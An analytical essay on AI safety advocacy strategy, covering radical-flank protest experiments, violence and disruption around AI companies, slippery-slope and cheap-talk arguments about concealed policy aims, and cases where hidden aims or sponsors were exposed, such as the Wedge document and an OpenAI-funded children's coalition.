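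*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from two experiments with fictional newspaper articles. In one, 485 people in Britain read about two groups protesting against a university's cut to its plant-based catering. Support for the larger, peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 when the smaller group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and its demonstration left a guard injured, compared with 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. That is a much bigger gain than Simpson and colleagues found. In the other, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking. The peaceful group's gain was too small to rule out chance, and the violent group lost support relative to the peaceful one.

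Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, a summary for animal advocates, points to a difference that may have affected the results. The American article said the two groups had been a single movement until they split over tactics, whereas the British one mentioned no shared past. If so, moderates may gain less from radicals who used to be their colleagues. The experiments differed in too many other ways to settle this.

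The largest experiment found that extreme protest did not benefit a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered survey of 8,001 people in France. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. If the five experimental groups were about equal in size, each had around 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect as small as the one in Simpson's experiments. Any benefit to moderate groups may depend on the country or on how researchers describe the groups, but the French result is a strong reason not to count on it.

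Other studies suggest that disruption usually harms a cause less than it harms the people who disrupt. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that found no evidence that the wider climate movement was damaged. Joly likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their support for the protesters' goals.

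The evidence that disruption draws attention is firmer. In Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, 2,573 people in Britain each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. Afterwards, they considered the environment a more important issue than did 649 people who read none. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) concludes that the group forced politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences without turning the public against Britain's climate target, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was more ambiguous.

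### What violence costs

The evidence is worse for moderates when the radical group is violent than when it uses nonviolent disruption such as blocking roads. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, including many that aimed to bring down a government. An armed group fighting for the same cause had no significant direct effect on whether the nonviolent campaign succeeded. But campaigns with an armed counterpart tended to attract fewer participants, and smaller campaigns failed more often. Governments also find it easier to justify repression when some of their opponents are armed.

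Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Peaceful protests shifted news coverage towards civil rights, while violent ones shifted it towards crime and social control. Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets whatever their politics, to separate the effect of the violence from the local conditions that produced it. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election.

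Dasch and colleagues cite similar findings from elsewhere, including a lower Green Party vote near places where environmentalists had committed sabotage. They cite the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 as an exception, because conservatives who lived near a mix of peaceful and violent protests were more supportive of the movement's main policy goals.

Haines and Wasow studied the same movement and came to opposite conclusions, but both could be correct. Donors may have given more to moderate organizations in the same years that frightened voters moved to the right. Similarly, after a violent incident, an AI policy group could attract more money and invitations and conclude that the radicals had helped, even though Congress had become less willing to pass anything the group wanted.

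### Protest and violence over AI

PauseAI and Stop AI both make radical demands, and differ mainly in whether they will break the law to achieve them. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI's London protest of 300 people as the largest about AI safety up to that point. They say PauseAI uses protests to show politicians how many people care, and keeps the protests "mainstream-coded". Its British branch also organized an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed, so a reputation for protesting has not deterred every politician.

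Stop AI chose disruption, and in February 2025 police arrested three of its members, including a co-founder, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Transformer reports that an employee of the public defender's office later walked on stage at an event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena for the protesters' trial. Stop AI attacks moderate groups as well as the companies. One member took over the stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic.

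In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after reports of a threat from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who tried to stop him from buying weapons. It condemned him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US also condemned violence, and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. Transformer reported that PauseAI had organized a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI accused. Both statements can be true, but they show how easily a reporter can connect two groups that say they are separate.

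A more serious attack came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". He said he had come to give a warning, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest. In June, police were still investigating whether the man accused of the April attack had an accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July, the court heard new details about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco,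 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

Nonviolent disruption also continued. In August 2026, students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed 13 of them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). A month later, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that Anthropic was building a way to monitor activism against AI, a possible sign of backlash from the industry. If such a system fails to distinguish marchers from attackers, lawful groups will suffer for threats they condemned.

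None of the experiments and surveys above concerned AI, so applying them to these events takes some guesswork. The M25 study depended on the radical group being well known, and 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the blockade began. People who have never heard of Stop AI can't compare a think tank with it. Any effect of its blockades is therefore probably strongest among people who already follow the subject, such as congressional aides and company staff, and general opinion polls would probably miss it. News of the attack on Altman's home reached a much larger audience, and attempted murder is more like the violence in Wasow's study than like a roadblock.

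### Whether the groups are separate enough

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that moderate AI safety groups would not benefit from a radical flank. He accepted that radicals can help moderates, but only when people see the two as clearly distinct. He doubted that people would see them that way if established organizations deliberately built the protest movement, and he expected the same funders to support both protesters and policy groups. MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety, was already helping to train movement builders. Trump administration officials were tracking AI safety funding and dismissing advice they could trace to the major funders.

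Leicht gives two further reasons to expect guilt by association. Few people know the field's history or its internal disagreements, so the public will form its impression of AI safety from whichever protest makes the news. The field also has determined opponents, who will blame the whole movement for every mistake a protester makes. As a precedent, he points to the damage to AI safety when Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, went bankrupt and was later imprisoned for fraud.

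Leicht also worries about losing existing support. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, partly because politicians believed ordinary voters opposed the ban. If AI safety funders had organized that opposition, supporters of the ban could have called it fake. He would prefer small groups with a particular constituency, such as the youth organization Encode, because a scandal at one of them would reflect less on the rest of the field.

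Social Change Lab partly supports Leicht. It suggests that its own result may apply best to large movements such as the climate movement, where people can tell radicals from moderates more easily. AI safety is small, and its people know one another. Transformer notes that the leaders of PauseAI's American and British groups both have a background in AI safety and effective altruism. The names are also confusing. Da Rui and Fournes begin by explaining that they speak for PauseAI and not for PauseAI US, but a senator's aide is unlikely to know that the two have different leaders and different approaches.

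The argument about shared money is less convincing for the protest groups that existed when Leicht wrote. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, across more than 15 countries, and was appealing for funds in 2026. ControlAI publicly attacks Coefficient Giving, and Stop AI insults effective altruists in person. Opponents can still allege a common plot, but they would have to explain the hostility between its supposed members. The argument would become stronger if the field's main funders followed Da Rui and Fournes's advice and paid for a mass movement.

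Da Rui and Fournes reply that policy groups can't succeed without organized public support. They describe a conference in Brussels at which a member of the European Parliament agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public backing. Borrowing from the activist Bill Moyer, they divide a movement into four roles: citizens who share the concern, organizers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who defy those institutions. They see PauseAI as the organizer, ControlAI and MIRI as reformers, and groups that draw on general hostility to AI as rebels. They think each role depends on the others, and they credit radical activists with widening the Overton window.

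PauseAI refuses to ally with groups that it expects to encourage violence, and promises to dissociate itself publicly from anyone who advocates it. Da Rui and Fournes say that the damage from a violent faction would be reversible if PauseAI acted fast and "catastrophic if not". PauseAI's central organization can also withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. These rules do more to prevent violence than to stop the public from associating PauseAI with it. PauseAI can expel a chapter, but it can't control a stranger who reads its website and buys a weapon, and a quick condemnation reaches only people who are still following the story.

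Cathy Rogers, who worked on Social Change Lab's research, is more optimistic about disruption that stops short of violence. She told Transformer that Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was unpopular but made the issue far more prominent, and that moderate groups then won policy changes. But Insulate Britain's demand was modest and easy to understand. Politicians could respond to the roadblocks by offering money for insulation, but they have no similarly easy way to give Stop AI part of what it wants.

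### What a hidden aim gives up

Hiding a radical aim spares a group some unpopularity. In the animal rights experiment, the first group lost almost two points out of seven when it demanded an end to all use of animals, about twice what it lost by using radical tactics. A think tank that privately wants a worldwide halt to AI development could expect to lose public support by saying so, at least until more people share its fears.

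But a think tank that hides its real aim gives up the chance to distinguish itself truthfully from the radicals. After a blockade or an attack, PauseAI can say that it wants a pause and rejects lawbreaking, and anyone can check both statements against what it published before. The think tank can reject lawbreaking just as sincerely, but if a reporter asks whether it shares the protesters' goal, it has to lie, refuse to answer or announce its real aim at a very bad time. If a leaked memo reveals the aim, opponents can use it to present the two groups as one, and Simpson and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink or reverse when people see the groups that way.

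The think tank also does not make other groups look moderate by comparison, because it keeps its support for a halt private. This loss is small if Simpson and colleagues are right that a group's demands hardly affect how people see other groups. It is larger if the 2017 experiments are a better guide to how people judge bills, since a public call for a halt might have made an audit requirement look like the middle option.

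Hiding a goal is especially a problem when moderates benefit from the threat that radicals pose. Officials who settle with moderates hope this will reduce the unrest, and the civil rights laws of the 1960s met demands that the NAACP had made openly for decades. An official who grants the think tank the audits it asked for, and then learns that it wants the same halt as the protesters blocking the door, will feel cheated and have less reason to make another deal. A group that asked for audits while admitting that it wanted a halt couldn't promise an end to the unrest either, but the official would have known that before agreeing.

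## Why opponents distrust modest demands

Suppose a senator wants AI companies to report their safety tests but fears a halt to AI development. When a policy group proposes a reporting bill, the senator has to consider where the bill might lead as well as what it does. Where it leads depends partly on the group's goals, which the senator can't observe. Some advocates like small wins because each one makes the next step easier, and a senator who opposes the next step can vote no for the same reason.

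### How a first step makes a second more likely

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. You may be able to draw a sensible line between the two decisions, but the risk depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw it there.

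One of Volokh's examples is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration could change attitudes, or discourage people from buying guns and so shrink the group that votes against confiscation. Volokh thinks it is more likely that registration would make confiscation easier to carry out, even if nobody has changed their mind about guns. Police with a register would know which homes to search and may have legal grounds for a warrant.

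He uses invented figures to show how moderates can help bring about the result they like least. In a city considering street cameras, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% (the moderates) want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Three in ten of those who want either kind of camera vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore fails with 42% of the vote, while a proposal for plain cameras passes with 56%. A few years later the cameras are already up, so adding face recognition costs nothing extra, and that proposal passes with 60%.

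A register of advanced chips and large training runs could do the same for a pause in AI development. A government would struggle to enforce a halt without knowing who is training what, and would find it easier with a register and experienced staff. MIRI says openly that its proposed "off-switch" is meant to make a later halt possible.

Most voters have no time to trace these connections, but they may suspect that the groups behind a bill know what comes next. Volokh describes a shortcut he calls the ad hominem heuristic, in which voters oppose even modest proposals from groups that want to go further, unless the proposals look very good. He thinks this is reasonable for a busy voter, although it can make public debate nastier. The shortcut gives groups a motive to hide their larger aims, and once voters realize this, they have reason to suspect even groups that have never mentioned one.

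### Why assurances prove little

A group can respond by saying "we want only this". Economists call such a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, nobody can verify it and it doesn't bind the speaker. In a 1982 model, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk conveys less information as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. A group that secretly wants a halt to AI development, for example, has a strong reason to mislead a senator who fears one.

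If a senator thinks that one in five policy groups is disguising its aim, and every group says that its stated aim is its real one, the senator has no reason to change that estimate. In practice the assurance is slightly informative, because a group that expects to meet the same senator for years has something to lose if it is caught lying.

Even a sincere assurance may not hold. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, recalls a New Jersey health official who said in 1993 that the concern was children's access to cigarette machines, and that there was "no 'slippery slope'" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The official may have been sincere, but could not speak for what the commission would want later.

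### The skeptic's calculation

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much suspicion a modest bill can survive. Say a reporting bill brings a skeptical legislator a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 2. If the sponsor secretly wants more, passing the bill also adds a 30% chance of a later measure that would cost the legislator 20. That is an expected loss of 6, so a bill from a disguised sponsor is worth 2 − 6 = −4. If the legislator believes that a share *p* of sponsors are disguised, the bill is worth:

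2(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 2 − 6*p*

The legislator gains by supporting it only while *p* is below one third.

| Believed share of disguised sponsors | Expected value of the bill |
|---|---|
| 0% | +2 |
| 20% | +0.8 |
| One third | 0 |
| 40% | −0.4 |
| 100% | −4 |

Suppose ten groups each propose such a bill, and two are disguised. A legislator who knows the proportion, but not which two, supports all ten bills. If a scandal then convinces the legislator that four in ten are disguised, although the true number is still two, the legislator rejects every bill. The eight sincere groups lose, and the legislator misses a gain of 2 on each of their bills. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, in which a measure that most people would like on its own fails because some of them fear what will follow.

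The threshold is the net gain divided by the expected later loss, so it falls as the later measure gets worse. If the legislator's loss from that measure were 100 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to about 7%. Someone who thinks a halt would hand the future to China may therefore reject a harmless reporting rule on slight suspicion. The example also favors sincere sponsors because it assumes that their bills carry no added risk, although other people could later use a register that a moderate group had won.

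### What could restore belief

An assurance is more believable when a group hiding a larger goal would lose more by giving it than a sincere group would. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, can work this way. Having to win the vote again is a loss for a group that wants a permanent reporting rule, but a greater one for a group that needs the rule as a foundation for a halt. If the clause cut the added chance of the harsher measure from 30% to 10%, the expected loss would fall from 6 to 2, and the legislator could support the bill unless certain that the group was hiding a larger goal.

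A sincere moderate can also oppose the next step on the record, for example by testifying against a pause. A group that secretly wants a pause could give the same testimony, but opponents would quote it as soon as the group began campaigning for one. Undecided people can't use this method, since someone who might support a pause after a serious accident can't honestly promise never to.

Volokh also looks for commitments that don't depend on anyone's word. A constitutional right to own guns, for instance, may make modest gun controls easier to pass, because gun owners have less reason to fear a ban. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* suggests packages in which each side wins something, so that neither gains momentum. For example, legislators could pair an AI reporting rule with faster permits for data centres. Volokh leaves open whether interest groups could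 make such deals last, since a later legislature can undo them.

A group that openly admits it wants a halt removes all doubt about its aims, so on these numbers the legislator should reject its bill. If suspicion is below one third, the group loses a bill that it could have passed by keeping quiet. Above one third, the legislator would have refused anyway, so the admission doesn't change that vote. Sincere moderates benefit most from such openness, because if every group that wanted a halt said so, the legislator could safely support the others.

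The open group can still offer a bill with a sunset clause. If the clause cut the added risk below 10%, the bill would be worth supporting even for a legislator who knew the group's aim. Soares recommends this kind of approach in MIRI's essay on courage. He suggests telling the senator what you believe, then offering to cooperate where your interests overlap.

### When the request is too small for the fear

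Soares also argues that a mild bill can arouse suspicion. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports, as SB 1047's supporters did. He thinks listeners can often sense that something is "fishy". They may conclude that the fear is fake, that larger demands will follow, or that the advocates are after something else, such as an advantage over competitors. An innocent explanation is that nothing stronger can pass, but listeners have to guess this unless the advocates say so.

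Soares gives an example suggesting that naming the fear changes the conversation. After Vice President J.D. Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. He had earlier warned that regulation would entrench existing companies, but now he was at least discussing the danger. One answer to a direct question is weak evidence, though, and some of Soares's friends took the answer as a bad sign.

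### The charge against Anthropic

Suspicion of a commercial motive was common in the Trump administration. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that favour an established company. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

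*Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks was responding to a new essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory. So Anthropic attracted the accusation while being frank about its fears. Saying more about those fears couldn't have answered Sacks, because a company that was faking them would also say it was afraid.

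Anthropic did lobby on AI laws, and it did so publicly. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading labs. Anthropic had also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. We can't tell from these positions why the company took them. A law aimed at leading labs is poorly suited to crushing startups, though someone worried about a slippery slope could reply that later laws will reach smaller companies. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, but the state's legislators had passed SB 53 in public.

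Sacks had something to gain. The administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and venture capitalists make money from startups like the ones he said he was defending. By the spring of 2026 he had left the White House and launched a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to campaign on AI. Anthropic's defenders weren't neutral either. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it.

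A more capable AI model may have weakened opponents' suspicion more than any rebuttal did. Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, later reported that Trump officials were reconsidering their view that fears about AI were overblown because of a new frontier model.

### Who pays the advocates

OpenAI looked for a hidden backer behind its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that the company had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it. It issued the subpoenas while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused its leaders of turning to profit-making without his knowledge.

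OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode, a group that had criticized its for-profit plans and helped draft SB 53. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI requested information about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. Encode's Nathan Calvin said that Musk didn't fund the group and had never spoken to it, and he called the subpoena an intimidation tactic. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied any intimidation and said that the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence for the lawsuit.

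*OpenAI #15*, an essay by a critic of the company, accepts that sending subpoenas is routine but argues that their scope was unusual. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another nonprofit, received a demand for all the group's funding sources and for documents about OpenAI's governance. Kwon said this was because Johnston had backed Musk's opposition to OpenAI's restructuring. That support is weak evidence of a secret alliance, since people worried about AI safety had their own reasons to oppose the restructuring.

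OpenAI had an interest in protecting its restructuring, and Calvin alleged that it had also asked California's governor to gut SB 53. Answering a broad subpoena takes a small nonprofit time and money, whatever the sender intends. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case was decided on a deadline, so it didn't settle whether anyone had secretly backed the nonprofits.

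In 2023 Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen to investigate AI. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers told Politico that this network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Other critics suspected that the staff would favour the big AI labs because Open Philanthropy had ties to some of them.

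Politico showed who paid the staff and where they worked, and voters have good reason to know both. But a placement doesn't show that someone hid an aim or changed a bill, and people often seek a grant because they already share the funder's concerns. Politico had no obvious interest beyond publishing a striking story. The researchers it quoted were in effect competing with the funded staff for Congress's attention, with far less money.

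By 2026 safety groups were also paying for videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, which supported experienced content creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their content dealt with AI's impact on society. Videos about either workplace automation or catastrophe counted. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million.

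The groups discussed these payments on the record, and creators could disagree with their funders. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". But a video about jobs could still mislead viewers if it didn't mention that a group worried mainly about extinction had helped pay for it.

Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology called AI safety groups "doomers" and accused them of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The super PACs were themselves spending on persuasion, to keep restrictions on the industry to a minimum. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that safety advocates were trying to help the labs, but he worried that many were "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. If he is right, mild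 proposals make it easier to believe that the companies have captured the safety groups.

Suspicion about money can also fall on people who join a cause later. Humans First grew out of a Center for AI Safety project whose early money came from Open Philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), it first tried to unite left and right, then relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter. Some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. Kremer replied that the group had separated from its founders before she joined, and that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. Her reasons may be sincere, but the group's origins gave opponents an easy way to dismiss its letter, in which more than 60 Trump loyalists asked for government approval of the most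 powerful models before release.

### Power and secrecy

Richard Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, suggests why stating one's motives may not end such suspicions. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" because it raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and prefers to hire people who share its concerns. He didn't mean that its members were selfish, and he thought every effective group does some of this. But outsiders can't easily distinguish someone who wants power to prevent a disaster from someone who just wants power, so they look at who would gain it. On this view, a group could be completely open about wanting a halt and still alarm people if its allies would enforce it.

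Ngo recommended informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also urged advocates to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that belief leads them to try to control other people. A later reviewer on the same forum thought his advice had made little difference, since American politics polarizes almost any prominent issue. That view looks too pessimistic so far, since Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders had both endorsed a joint declaration on AI policy by the spring of 2026.

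Oliver Habryka feared a harsher reaction to undisclosed networks. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, he said he had often heard of people in Washington recruiting others who worried about extinction into policy jobs while asking them to play down their connections. OliviaJ, the other participant, recalled a few people in AI governance asking her to play down their friendship. Habryka expected officials who discovered such a network to react as in the McCarthy era. They wouldn't know who belonged to it, so "paranoia is really the only option", and they would suspect every advocate of hiding their real aims.

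OliviaJ was more forgiving, because journalists can be hostile and some of the stigma around effective altruism seemed undeserved. She settled on answering honestly when asked but not always raising the subject. Habryka thought people should hide such ties only when they seriously expected an unreasonable response, as dissidents do under a dictatorship. Both were glad Politico had written about the network, and OliviaJ thought the exposure had so far hindered policy staff very little. They considered publishing their own account of the connections in Washington, but Habryka doubted he could write it because he had agreed to keep too many secrets.

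## What happened when concealed aims came out

According to OliviaJ, exposure did little harm to the policy staff in Washington. It has hurt others more, with outcomes ranging from a few days of awkward headlines to a lost federal lawsuit. Some hid an aim, others hid a reason or a sponsor, and in Anthropic's case people still dispute whether anyone hid anything.

### The Wedge document

The Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, promotes intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. In public, its fellows presented this as a scientific theory that took no position on who the designer was. This mattered in court because the Supreme Court had struck down a Louisiana law in 1987 that made schools teach creationism alongside evolution.

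In about 1998 the institute's staff wrote a plan with wider aims. They wanted to "defeat scientific materialism" and its moral and political legacies, and to replace it with the understanding that God created nature and human beings. Criticism of Darwin was to be the thin end of a wedge. In early 1999 an office worker who had been asked to photocopy the plan gave it to a friend, who put it online. The institute later called it a fundraising proposal and said it was not secret. That was partly true, since Phillip Johnson, the law professor who led the movement, had described the wedge strategy in a 1997 book.

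For more than five years the leak had little visible effect. In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted to tell biology students about intelligent design, and eleven parents sued. At the trial, *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, the philosopher Barbara Forrest explained the plan to the court. Judge John E. Jones III had to decide whether the policy had a religious purpose or effect, so the movement's motives were legally relevant, and he cited the plan as evidence of them. In November 2005 voters removed all eight board members who stood for re-election, and in December Jones ruled the policy unconstitutional. The district agreed to pay about $1 million of the parents' legal costs.

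The parents might well have won without the leak. Their lawyers also had drafts of an intelligent design textbook, which showed that "creation" and related words had been replaced about 150 times soon after the 1987 ruling. Board members had talked about Christianity at public meetings, and the judge found that some of them had lied about it. The Dover ruling was a loss for the school district and for one legal strategy, but the Discovery Institute, which had advised Dover against the policy, survived it. In 2008 Louisiana passed a science education law that the institute supported. Public opinion on evolution barely changed. Gallup found that 45% of Americans believed God created humans in their present form in 2004, and 46% in 2006.

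### Gruber and the health law

While Congress debated the Affordable Care Act in 2009, President Obama insisted that the penalty for going without health insurance was not a tax. In 2013 Jonathan Gruber, an MIT economist whom the administration had paid nearly $400,000 for his modelling, told a conference that the bill was written "in a tortured way" so that Congress's budget office would not count the penalty as a tax. He called a lack of transparency "a huge political advantage" and credited "the stupidity of the American voter" for the bill's passage. He said he wished the process could have been open, but he would rather have the law than not.

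The recording was online for a year before it spread in November 2014, just after the Republicans had won the Senate. Rich Weinstein, an investment adviser who had lost his insurance plan, found it while working through hours of Gruber's talks.

The episode hurt Gruber much more than it hurt the law. A House committee questioned him in December 2014, he apologized for remarks he called glib and insulting, and Vermont stopped paying him for work on its own health plan. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's regular poll, 36% of Americans viewed the law favourably in October 2014 and about 40% did around the turn of the year. In June 2015 the Supreme Court upheld the law's subsidies by six votes to three, although opponents had drawn attention to another recording in which Gruber seemed to support their reading of the text. Congress failed to repeal the law in 2017.

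One reason is that Gruber told people little they didn't already know about the penalty. The government had defended it in court as a tax, and the Supreme Court upheld it as one in 2012. The new part was his contempt for voters, which embarrassed the law's supporters but gave them no reason to want the law repealed. The remarks may have made people more suspicious of the next health bill, but nobody seems to have measured that.

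### Obama and same-sex marriage

As a candidate for the Illinois Senate in 1996, Obama told a gay newspaper in Chicago that he favoured legalizing same-sex marriage. In his 2008 presidential campaign he said that he believed marriage was between a man and a woman, and he supported civil unions. His former strategist David Axelrod explained the difference in a 2015 memoir, *Believer*. He wrote that opposition was strong in Black churches, and that Obama had reluctantly taken the advice of "more pragmatic folks like me" and moved to civil unions. Obama replied that Axelrod was confusing Obama's personal feelings with his policy position. He said he had always wanted equal legal rights for same-sex couples and had struggled to reconcile that with other people's religious feelings.

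Republicans called him a liar, and the story faded within days. Gallup put his approval in the mid-to-high forties before and after. No major gay rights group broke with him.

The timing of the disclosure helped Obama. By 2015 he had publicly supported same-sex marriage for almost three years, most Americans agreed with him, and he would never stand for election again. Those who had most wanted him to say it sooner had got what they wanted. The people with the best claim to have been misled were those who voted for him in 2008 partly because he said he opposed same-sex marriage. They could do nothing about it, so the fact that he suffered little politically doesn't show that no one was wronged.

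### A children's coalition that OpenAI paid for

OpenAI publicly supported a children's safety law, but some of its allies didn't know it was behind the coalition asking for their help. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored it. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026, the two organizations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) announced as a joint effort.

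The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked other children's groups for support. On 1 April, the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had created the coalition. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of the findings. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement, and OpenAI provided all its money. Neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned the company. Its February emails described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer. In March, when the coalition was asking groups to endorse general principles, it no longer named OpenAI even in small print. Zukas writes for a company that sells privacy software and is openly hostile to OpenAI, but Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification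 Requirements for AI* relays the same core facts.

Two of the 14 member organizations resigned when they learned that OpenAI was paying, and a third first heard of OpenAI's involvement from the Standard's reporter. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but did not call them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, found out about OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join. "I don't want OpenAI to write their own rules" for dealing with children, he said, as quoted in Wilkins, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

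OpenAI and coalition members responded that they were "fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation", according to The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. This defended their goal but did not explain the emails. OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment by the time of publication. Zukas and Gizmodo both suspect a further motive, because Sam Altman is involved with a second company that sells age verification, which the measure would have encouraged. This is weak evidence, since Common Sense also wanted age checks and had no such interest.

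It's hard to separate the effect of the exposure from the hostility that came before it. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, had already joined children's advocates in a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, partly because they thought it would limit families' ability to sue. A week after the Standard's report, Golin said in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) that the company's new child safety proposals came from "the same old playbook". In May, OpenAI endorsed a federal bill on children's online safety. Golin welcomed this as a sign of momentum in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI's Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), and said that parents and advocates deserved more of a hearing than technology companies.

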